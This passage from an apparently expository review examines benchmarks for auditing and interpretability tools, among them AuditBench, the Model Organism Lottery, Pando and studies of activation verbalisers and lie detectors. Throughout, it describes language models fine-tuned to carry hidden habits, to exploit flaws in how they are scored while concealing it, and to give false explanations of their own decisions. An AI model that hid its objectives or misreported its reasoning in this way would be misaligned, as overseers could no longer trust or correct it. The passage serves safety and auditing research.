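The case for synthetic features is that a measure of feature quality ought to work where the features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that their data reproduce patterns from real language models: Matryoshka SAEs score well on feature quality despite mediocre reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs score poorly on feature quality despite good reconstruction, and supervised probes beat both. If the same SAEs succeed and fail in both settings, a proxy that tracks the ground truth in one may well track it in the other.

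Part of this argument is circular. The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs have better features in real models comes from SAEBench's proxies, including TPP and SCR. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support the synthetic data by citing its agreement with this evidence, and Chanin then uses the synthetic data to judge the proxies. The advantage of supervised probes is better evidence because researchers established it separately, by comparing how accurately each method classifies text.

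A second difficulty is that nobody knows which parameters would make the simulation match a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they can't tell how many features a real model has, how strongly they are correlated or how much they overlap, and that some features may not be linear directions. When Chanin repeated the audit on three variants of the data, the correlation between SCR and MCC at the usual setting was 0.90 in one and −0.10 in another. Neither figure is precise, because each variant had only five trained SAEs.

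The synthetic probing tasks also rely on an assumption about how human categories relate to a model's features. Chanin's tasks use single features or simple combinations, such as "capital L or lowercase l". A category like "nurse" may correspond to something much messier, and a proxy based on dataset labels depends on how such categories relate to the model's features.

Tests on synthetic features are therefore better for rejecting proxies than for approving them. SCR ranked a perfect SAE below many imperfect ones, and on a real model its score fell during training. Anyone who still wanted to use SCR would have to explain why it should work better when the true features are unknown. Sparse probing's success shows only that it tracks recovery if features are linear and the categories are simple combinations of them. Autointerp and RAVEL don't have even that much support from known features.

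## Hidden behaviours planted by fine-tuning: AuditBench and the Model Organism Lottery study

Researchers usually make a model organism by training a finished language model further on new examples (*fine-tuning*) until it has the habit they want. In an auditing test, an investigator then examines the model and tries to name the habit without having been told what it is. A tool gets credit if the investigator does better with it than without it.

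In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind with human investigators. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four teams found the hidden objective. Such games are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore built a large set of models and used an AI agent to investigate them.

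### AuditBench

AuditBench has 56 models, all made from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, with 14 habits between them, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each habit in two ways. In *transcript distillation*, they fine-tuned the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the habit and 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they fine-tuned it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model, under the fictional name PRISM-4, had shown the habit.

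Many of these models revealed the habit when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to train them to conceal it. The weaker method trains the model on answers that don't reveal the habit, and the stronger one (KTO) also penalises answers that do.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, which can chat with the model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the planted habit, and it succeeds if another language model judges that any of them matches. It gets 16 attempts at each model with each tool.

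With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool asks the model to continue raw text outside the chat format, with a second model writing a wide variety of openings. It is a black-box tool, since it uses only inputs and outputs. The five white-box tools, which read or change activations, helped on only one type of model:

| Planted with | Concealment training | Average success over all tools | Change from chat alone with a white-box tool |
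|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 51.3% | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Weaker | | less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Stronger | 22.2% | −3.8 points |

The text-continuation tool did best on models whose hidden behaviour was planted with documents, where it succeeded 86.6% of the time after the weaker concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this fits the way they trained these models, since a model that has learned to continue documents about PRISM-4's habit will sometimes produce more of them. The tool helped much less on models trained with transcripts, and hardly at all after the stronger concealment training.

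The white-box tools may have had a smaller advantage of the same kind. Sheshadri and colleagues refined them on 12 models, all with the weaker concealment training, and white-box tools did best on models with that training. The results include at least some of the 12. One of these is the paper's showcase for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a model sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator found this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE.

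### What the label covers

AuditBench labels each model with the behaviour its trainers intended to plant. To check each label, the trainers generated 50 scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour and had a language model judge the model's responses. Every model showed its intended behaviour more strongly than Llama did without the fine-tuning.

That is a low bar, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter, preregistered one to 13 AuditBench models. The habit had to appear in more than half of the responses to prompts meant to trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed that of a control not trained to have the habit, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference at 20 percentage points or more. Only 7 of the 13 passed. The control was Qwen 3, so these were presumably the smaller Qwen versions of the models,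 not the Llama ones behind AuditBench's main results. Still, if a model rarely shows its habit, a tool's failure to detect it may not be a flaw in the tool.

The label can also be incomplete. Llama already had quirks before any were planted, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that an investigator may find one of those. The benchmark would count that real discovery as a wrong guess. A separate problem for lie detectors is that the label doesn't cover whether the model believes what it hides.

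### Traces of the planting

A tool can also name the right habit by picking up side effects of the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that other researchers or they themselves had fine-tuned on a single narrow subject. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

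δ_j = average over texts of [h_j(fine-tuned) − h_j(original)]

Here h_j is the activation at token j in the middle layer. They translated δ into words. They also used *steering*, which means adding a multiple of δ to the model's activations as it writes. For a model trained to love cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote something about cats.

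An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could ask the model up to five questions. It identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the results, it did so for 39% of them, even with 50 questions.

Suppose fine-tuning changes the activation on a text x by d + g(x), where d is the same for every text and g(x) is zero unless the text is relevant to the habit. The average difference on unrelated texts is then exactly d. This is a problem for benchmarks because a tool that reads d can name the subject without any information about g, the part that depends on the text. The agent's grades are consistent with this. It got the broad subject for 91% of the models, but scored at least 4 points out of 5, which generally requires the details, for only 30%.

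Minder and colleagues suspect that δ comes from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by favouring baking-related words whatever the text. They tested this by resetting the fine-tuned model's activations along δ to the original model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried, while those on ordinary web text got better in two of them.

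Broad fine-tuning, such as the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. A tool that relies on δ may therefore detect the planting rather than the habit, and it would lose that advantage on a habit that developed in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data partly fixes this problem. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, no agent could reliably identify even the subject, but the models also learned the planted facts less well.

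### The Model Organism Lottery

AuditBench varied the training recipe without controlling how strongly each model showed its habit, so a model could be easier to audit simply because its habit was stronger. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) varied the recipe while keeping the habit's strength nearly constant. It used three harmless habits: repeating eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military.

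Six of their recipes add a fine-tuning stage to a finished model. This stage uses transcripts, synthetic documents, or *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), in which the model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour one over the other. Each of these three methods has one version with only its own data and another with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. For the seventh recipe, *integrated DPO*, Szablewski and colleagues instead repeated part of the model's original training, with pairs that show the habit making up less than 2.5% of the roughly 380,000 pairs.

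They applied all seven recipes to all three habits in two small models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. This gave 61 models, including some reruns and a set trained on regenerated data. They made 96 more by *distillation*, in which a fresh model (the student) learns from the answers of a model that shows the habit (the teacher). The student and teacher always had different architectures, and some teachers were ordinary models that had only been told to act out the habit.

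The researchers adjusted the amount and speed of training until each recipe produced the habit about equally often, measured on 435 relevant prompts per habit. The rates were roughly 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines. Every directly trained model's rate was within six percentage points of the integrated version's, except for two cake models with slightly lower rates. The habits almost never appeared on 1,000 unrelated prompts.

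The tools then had to find the habit using prompts that don't trigger it, mostly by comparing the model with the original model. Two of the four tools were steering and the *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe activations in words. The other two, the *logit lens* and the *Jacobian lens*, turn an activation into probabilities for the next word. The table shows how much probability the logit lens gave to submarine-related words in the five OLMo models that Szablewski and colleagues kept in this comparison.

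| Recipe | Relevant answers that mention submarines | Logit lens, last layer | Logit lens, one layer earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.208 | 0.101 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 0.162 | 0.008 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.687 | 0.003 |

At the last layer, the habit was 20 times as readable in the most readable model as in the least readable one, although the least readable model mentioned submarines slightly more often than the other. One layer earlier, the model that was most readable at the last layer was the least readable of the five.

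Distillation also had a large effect. The activation oracle led to the right habit 41.1% of the time for directly trained models but only 16.3% for students distilled from them. The figure was 28.9% for students whose teachers had learned from transcripts and 5.6% for students of DPO teachers. Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest oracle and steering scores for almost every habit and base model.

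Few other patterns were consistent. The ranking of the recipes varied by habit and by tool, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Mixing in unrelated data lowered the oracle's score substantially in two of eight comparisons, raised it substantially in two, and made little difference in four. Replacing the submarine data with newly generated examples of the same habit generally made the models less readable. Chance in training doesn't seem to explain all this, because retraining the cake models on the same data in a different order changed the scores very little. But the cake habit was hard to read anyway, so that check may have missed some variation.

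### Why the same habit can look different inside

The habit rate depends on a model's outputs for relevant prompts, while the tools read its activations on unrelated ones. Matching two models' habit rates barely constrains those activations. In the terms used above, two models can have the same g and very different d.

The results for integrated training fit Minder and colleagues' explanation well. Only about 2% of the training pairs concerned submarines, so a constant bias towards submarines would have made the model worse on the other 98%. In unmixed fine-tuning, every example rewards that bias.

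Distillation may work for a similar reason. Students learned from all of the teacher's answers to relevant prompts, including those without the habit. When the teacher favours Italian food in about one answer in eight, a student with a constant bias towards it would fit the other seven badly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the original fine-tuning data had an unnatural style. Students see only the teacher's answers, which are closer to how a model normally writes.

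Mixing in unrelated data often didn't make habits harder to read, although the same logic predicts that it should have. One reason may be that Szablewski and colleagues held the habit's strength constant. Dilution weakens the habit, so they had to train longer to restore it. Their cake model trained with DPO on OLMo was trained on about 6,750 cake examples when unrelated data was mixed in, compared with 2,688 when it wasn't. Minder and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed, so some of the drop they measured could reflect weaker habits. The two studies also used different texts and tools, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

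Models with similar habit rates may still behave differently. Two models can both mention submarines in 75% of their answers, one in passing and the other at length. In *the model organism lottery*, a forum summary of an earlier version of the study, Szablewski and colleagues suspect that their recipes produced differences in behaviour that the single rate doesn't capture. This would weaken the conclusion that the recipe changes only the internals. The label would still be inadequate, because a benchmark that names the habit "submarines" treats all of these models as having the same answer.

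### Criteria for a valid test model

Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that affect the test. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three criteria for a model with a planted habit:

- It should show the habit when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.
- It should keep the original model's knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation.
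- Its written reasoning and its activations on general prompts should look like the original's.

They checked what 11 earlier projects had measured. All 11 reported how often the habit appeared, but none fully reported general chat ability. They classed Marks and colleagues, AuditBench and the Lottery study as measuring only the habit. That is a little harsh, because AuditBench also checked for damage to instruction-following, and the Lottery study ran a basic test of coherence.

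Planting a behaviour can damage a model considerably. *your model organisms might be fried*, a 2026 research note from a team at Arcadia Alignment, examined AuditBench's Qwen models that were trained on documents. Without the system prompt that introduces them as PRISM-4, the models still mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker in 15.2% of responses. In a sample of those responses, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of these also described the hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. So about 3% of all responses revealed the behaviour when nothing in the prompt called for it. One of AuditBench's creators replied in the comments that the main results used the Llama models, and attributed a separate problem, broken reasoning in the Qwen models, to the format used to train them.

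Planted habits are sometimes easier to find in less damaged models. Wang and colleagues found that, across 19 of the Lottery models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). They then built their own models with biases in medical reasoning, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the racial bias in models with better medical accuracy, but less of a gender bias in models with better chat ability. These are correlations, as Wang and colleagues stress, and they differ from one bias to another, so there is no simple way to correct a benchmark score for damage to the model.

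Their training advice also conflicts with earlier advice. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Wang and colleagues recommend against mixing in chat data without a specific reason, because it made the written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. Their models had almost no activation traces to begin with, so mixing had nothing to fix. They prefer DPO to training on demonstrations, followed by *merging*, which averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

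W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_fine-tuned

In one of their models, the bias was as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but it faded at q = 0.6 and below.

One of the criteria, whether activations look natural, could introduce a new bias because Wang and colleagues measure it with Minder and colleagues' method. A benchmark that kept only the models that pass would exclude those on which the method works, so similar tools would get low scores because of how the models were selected. This may be fair if naturally occurring behaviours leave no traces that the method can detect, but nobody has yet been able to check that assumption.

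### The case for planted habits

As with IHDP, whoever generates the test cases influences which method performs best, even if every label is correct. Here the influence comes from the training recipe, which is harder to reason about than a formula because nobody can tell from the recipe which tools it will favour.

A defender of these benchmarks can reply that planted behaviours still allow a fair comparison because every tool is tested on the same models. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *narrow finetuning is different*, urge caution about extrapolating from such models but add that some of the models' odd properties might be realistic. For example, a future model that schemes might show signs of it even in unrelated contexts. If so, a tool that detects those signs would be useful.

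The Lottery study shows that the order of the recipes changes with the tool, but it scores its tools on different scales, so it can't settle whether comparisons between tools are reliable. AuditBench does compare tools on one scale, and there the effect of white-box tools ranged from a gain of almost 7 points to a loss of almost 4, depending on the recipe. Each of the four recipes makes up a quarter of the benchmark, so an overall average reflects that choice, much as ACIC 2016's average reflected its mix of settings. A comparison deserves more trust if it comes out the same way on every recipe, as it did for logit lens and SAEs, which gave little benefit on any of the four. Even that result covers only four recipes and one base model, and Szablewski and colleagues advise against treating any single model's result as meaningful.

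The argument that planted habits can reveal a tool's failures is stronger. If a tool misses a habit even though fine-tuning left obvious traces, it is unlikely to do better on a habit without such traces. This assumes that planting makes the habit easier for that tool to find, and Wang and colleagues' results for the logit lens give some reason to doubt that. It also assumes that the tool itself was at fault. In AuditBench, the investigator never used the basic text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and did no better than with chat alone. When Sheshadri and colleagues automated the prompts, a tool with the same kind of access was the most successful in the benchmark.

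## Explanations scored by predicting behaviour: Pando and counterfactual tests

Researchers can score an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do on new inputs, a standard known as *counterfactual simulatability*. In AuditBench, by contrast, an investigator has to name a planted habit. When the test is prediction, the label is the model's actual behaviour, so it can't be wrong, apart from random variation between responses.

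A good predictor might do just as well without the explanation, so these tests need a *black-box baseline* that uses only inputs and outputs.

### Edited restaurant reviews

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations of models that predict a restaurant review's star rating. Crowdworkers rewrote real reviews to change one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and leave the rest alone. In a toy example, a review that praises the lobster and complains about the waiter becomes one that complains about both. These rewrites expanded the dataset from 2,299 reviews to 15,089 texts.

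If N(x) is the list of scores a model gives to the possible ratings of review x, the effect of an edit is

effect = N(edited review) − N(original review).

An explanation method has to estimate this difference without access to the edited review, and its error is the distance between its estimate and the real effect. A simple baseline, which found another review with the same combination of aspects as the edited one and ran the model on it, did best or tied for best. However, it had more information than some of the other methods, which weren't given the direction in which the aspect had changed.

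The label is exact for those two texts, but as a measure of "the effect of the food" it also depends on how the editor rewrote the review. In *LIBERTy* (2026), Toker, Calderon and colleagues replaced the human editors with a simulation. They specified, for example, how a job applicant's gender affects education and work experience, and GPT-4o wrote a personal statement from the resulting values. To change one value, they recomputed everything that depends on it and had GPT-4o write a new statement from the same template.

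On CEBaB, the best explanations had come from asking a language model to write the edited review, and matching with existing reviews did worse. On LIBERTy, five matching methods did better, with average errors of 0.34 to 0.51, compared with 0.55 for edits written by a language model. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human editors, which helps only when human editors supply the labels. They also point out that matching draws its candidates from the process that generated LIBERTy's labels, so the new benchmark may have its own bias. The two benchmarks also measure somewhat different effects, because changing an applicant's gender in LIBERTy can change their education too, whereas CEBaB's editors tried to hold everything else constant.

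### Hidden rules and honest or dishonest explanations

Language models can also explain themselves when asked. If a model will state its rule, a tool that extracts the rule from its activations adds nothing, but the tool may look impressive next to a baseline that doesn't involve asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training models to be honest, silent or misleading about their rules.

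Pando fine-tuned 720 copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to make yes/no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or flagging a policy violation. Each input has ten named fields, such as a car's brand, price and condition. Each model learned a random decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. The simplest trees are rules like "yes if the car is used". A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully. Another third learned to cite a false rule based on different fields, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

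An agent then receives ten inputs with the model's decisions, plus the output of one tool on those inputs. GPT-5.1 infers a rule from this, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the percentage of the model's decisions that the agent predicts correctly.

| What the agent sees besides the ten examples | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
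| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The gradients are computed for the words in each field, and RelP (relevance patching) refines the same idea. Circuit tracing follows the input's influence through learned features to the output.

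When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked better than any of the tools. When they were absent or false, the two gradient methods beat using the examples alone by roughly 3 to 5 points, while the other three tools never gained more than half a point. The gradient methods helped most when examples were scarce. With only three examples, RelP led by about 10 points.

No agent in this comparison received both the model's explanation and a tool's output. The results therefore show that asking an honest model can replace these tools, but not whether a tool would add anything to an honest explanation.

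Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the tools failed. For the car models, they scored each field with each tool and measured what the scores depended on. Whether the field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores but only 2% for the logit lens, whose scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. An SAE feature for BMWs has the same problem, since it fires when the car is a BMW whether or not the model uses the brand.

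### A limit on what internal access can add

Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which always sees X as well. Zhong and colleagues prove that

Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X) ).

I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing W reduces uncertainty about Y when the rest is already known. It is measured here in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If a tool adds 0.005 nats, the gain is at most √(0.005/2) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

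A predictor who thinks "yes" has probability p will guess the more likely answer and be right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. If the tool changes p to p′, this can rise by at most |p′ − p|. By Pinsker's inequality, |p′ − p| is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the two predictions. The average of that divergence is the mutual information, and the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average, so the average gain in accuracy is at most the square root of half the mutual information.

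If a predictor is undecided and the tool moves its estimate to 55% or 45% equally often, its accuracy rises from 50% to 55%. The tool has supplied almost exactly 0.005 nats of information, so the bound is nearly tight. If the predictor is already 90% sure of "yes" and the tool moves this to 80% or 100% equally often, the predictor guesses "yes" either way. Its accuracy doesn't improve, although the tool has supplied 0.075 nats. A tool may therefore be informative even if it doesn't improve accuracy, although it can't improve the best predictor's accuracy without adding information.

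The bound also assumes that the predictor makes the best possible use of the examples, which GPT-5.1 doesn't. Zhong and colleagues ran a baseline that generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples, and predicts by a vote among them. It uses no information from inside the model, yet it scored 77.1% on models without explanations, 76.3% on truthful ones and 78.5% on misleading ones, where RelP scored 78.7%. Some of RelP's advantage may therefore come from making up for GPT-5.1's weak inference rather than from adding information the examples lacked. However, the comparison slightly favours the baseline, which is built around the fact that the rules are trees, and RelP still led by about 3 points on the other two groups.

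### When the truth is a list of input fields

Pando's accuracy labels are the models' own decisions, so they don't depend on any theory of how the models work. Zhong and colleagues say they do not claim that the models run decision trees internally. An agent that predicts the decisions has recovered the models' behaviour but not the computation that produces it.

The choice of rules could still favour some tools. Every rule uses a few of ten named fields, and the gradient methods give the agent a score for each field. The agent also reads in its prompt that higher-scoring fields are more likely to be in the rule. An agent with an SAE instead gets a list of features with descriptions and has to work out which fields they refer to.

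Zhong and colleagues also score how well each agent identifies the relevant fields. On this measure, RelP's lead over the examples alone was 16.8 points for models without explanations, compared with 4.7 on accuracy. A field counts as relevant if changing its value at random changes the model's output more than 1% of the time. This is very similar to what gradients measure, which is how the output responds to small changes in the field. The labels and the method therefore rely on much the same operation, as in InterpBench. This does less harm here because the labels also agree with a second source, the fields in the planted trees.

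Format alone doesn't explain the other tools' failure. When Zhong and colleagues converted the SAE outputs into field scores, the scores distinguished relevant fields from irrelevant ones no better than chance. This conversion was crude, since it counted how often the feature descriptions mentioned a field. Adding field scores to the logit lens didn't improve it either. Zhong and colleagues also let an AI agent try 78 variations over about a day, and the best improved on RelP by only 1 or 2 points.

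The results suggest that these tools are poor at showing which of several listed inputs a small model relies on. Pando provides little evidence about rules that depend on something the input doesn't list, such as whether a customer sounds annoyed. Zhong and colleagues mention such hidden features as a possible extension.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Like AuditBench's habits, Pando's rules come from fine-tuning, and the training method can change how well a tool works. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of behaviour that nobody had planted in the models. They ran models on 4,714 prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collected 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for unexpected behaviour in the responses, edited the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause, and measured how often the behaviour occurred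 after each edit.

In one case, a user asked about code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Given 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma 3 got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for instance by answering 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names apparently caused it.

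Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a certain edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped claims in between. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought each one worth testing.

A second model, the predictor, reads the conversation and estimates the probability that a claim is true. In some runs it can also use one of three tools up to five times. Two of these tools, activation oracles and SAEs, appeared in earlier tests. The third is the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), in which one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The table shows AUROC (here, how reliably the predictor ranks true claims above false ones) for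 1,294 claims about the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

| Predictor sees | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers varied the number of tool calls.

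The tools changed some of the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to "this edit won't matter". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they described one as causing the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

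In one case, Gemma had to choose a channel on the streaming site Twitch and picked "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. Since xqc is one, Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would not change Gemma's choice. Opus had predicted the effect correctly without the NLA.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same kinds of tools do better on planted habits because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that stand out from the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which also contains much that has no effect on the behaviour.

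The study let the tools read activations but not change them. The label comes from an intervention on the prompt, so a predictor that could patch or steer the model would come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. This restriction keeps the method and the label from sharing an operation, but it excludes causal methods such as patching and steering. The study also didn't test gradients, the only kind of internal access that helped in Pando, so its negative result applies only to the three activation-reading tools it tested.

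### Do descriptions of activations add anything to the text?

Researchers call tools like activation oracles and NLAs *verbalisers*. Their answers can look insightful when they only repeat what the model has just read.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this with questions from earlier work, such as what currency a country has. A verbaliser trained to answer questions about Llama 3.1's activations was right 64% of the time, as was Llama itself when given only the original text and the question. They also reconstructed the text from the activations and answered from the reconstruction, which worked about as well on most of the tasks. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues later called this problem *text inversion* in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026).

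Li and colleagues then trained a model on facts about invented people, which the verbaliser had never seen. When people's names hinted at their nationality, the verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that names gave no hint, this fell to 3%. They also taught the facts to the verbaliser but not to the model it was describing. A faithful verbaliser should have found nothing in that model, but this one gave the answers it had been taught 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, because it was reporting its own knowledge.

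The verbaliser may not be the only cause of the failure on unfamiliar facts. In a related test, a simple probe trained on the activations got only 18% to 38% of such facts right, so they may have been hard for any method to read from the activations.

Other results show that verbalisers can report information that isn't in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three versions of one model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. Given identical text, the verbaliser produced a different answer for each version, which text inversion can't explain. But these are fine-tuned models again, and their secrets may be unusually easy to read.

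Bauer and colleagues studied a case without a planted secret, asking why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. An activation oracle that saw the last 50 tokens' activations scored 2.10 out of 5 for correctness, higher than a baseline in which Qwen3-8B read the full text. With only the final token's activation, the oracle scored 1.26. However, the baseline was a small model, and a stronger reader might have inferred more from the text. Karvonen and colleagues used Opus as their reader and found no benefit from an oracle.

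Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that when a conversation settles whether a statement is true, a natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) description can't carry more information about that than the conversation does. The model computes its activations from the conversation, and the description comes from the activations, so the description can lose information but not add any. Denamganaï measured the loss by asking a language model to pick a true account of a conversation from among similar false ones, using either the NLA description or the conversation as evidence. On a scale where 0% is the score with shuffled evidence and 100% is perfect, NLA descriptions scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another, while the conversation scored 92% to 100%.

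Denamganaï also added hints to multiple-choice questions and tested whether an NLA's descriptions reveal when the model chose its answer because of the hint. To label each case, Denamganaï ran the model again with the hint removed. A linear probe found this information in the activations, but readers of the NLA's descriptions recovered little of it. This is a better test of a verbaliser because the conversation alone doesn't settle the question, and the probe shows that the activations contain relevant information.

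### Prediction without truth or mechanism

An explanation can help a reader predict even when most of its claims are false or unsupported. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues gave a language model only an NLA's description and asked it to choose the true continuation of the text from ten options. For four published NLAs, it chose correctly at least 96% of the time, although the text contradicted or didn't support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names. A reader could still tell that the passage was about somebody's real name. Lek and colleagues checked claims against the text, so a correct statement about the internal processing of the model being explained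 could also count as unsupported, but the invented names would still be errors.

Good prediction also doesn't identify a mechanism. The explanation that Gemma misread randomNum because of its parameter names predicts what happens when someone renames them, but it doesn't show where the names enter the computation or what the network does with them. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations are claims about behaviour.

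They also concede that their test has no direct use, since anyone who can run the edited prompt can see the result without predicting it. It serves as a proxy for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested. They regard failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for the harder ones. That is reasonable but not certain, because in their examples the prompt already contains the cause, and a strong reader can often spot it. Internal evidence might be more useful when the text contains no clues to the cause.

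Prediction tests also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a Pando model followed its rule except on one input in a thousand. A set of 90 new inputs would include such an exception only about 9% of the time, and even then an agent unaware of it would usually lose only about one point. The natural-behaviour study left out anything that appeared in fewer than 30% of responses, because rarer behaviour is harder to measure reliably. More samples would help with uncommon behaviour, but not with behaviour that appears only under conditions nobody has thought to include, which worries auditors most.

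## Lie detectors tested on models whose beliefs must be verified

Researchers can get the right answers for a prediction test by running the model, but they can't label lies that way, because a false output isn't necessarily a lie. Under a common definition, a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes is false. If researchers fine-tune a model to say that the sky is green, it may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It may also have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to produce those words in response to certain prompts without any belief on the matter. The output is the same in all three cases, so to test whether a lie detector can tell them apart, researchers first need another way to do so.

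Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, say that a model has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps predict its behaviour. This doesn't require anything like human experience. We can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because we have a fair idea of what it wants. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if anything, and in a conversation it only produces text. If it contradicts itself, there may be no other action to show which statement it believed.

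### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus mainly on *strategic deception*, systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They argue that researchers have too few examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception, and describe three ways apparent examples can mislead.

Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. One of their examples is a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model is probably producing a trained response, not trying to make Alice believe anything. They compare this to a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it probably isn't reasoning about what the owner believes. Researchers can similarly change a model's situation and check whether the model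 adapts as a deceiver would.

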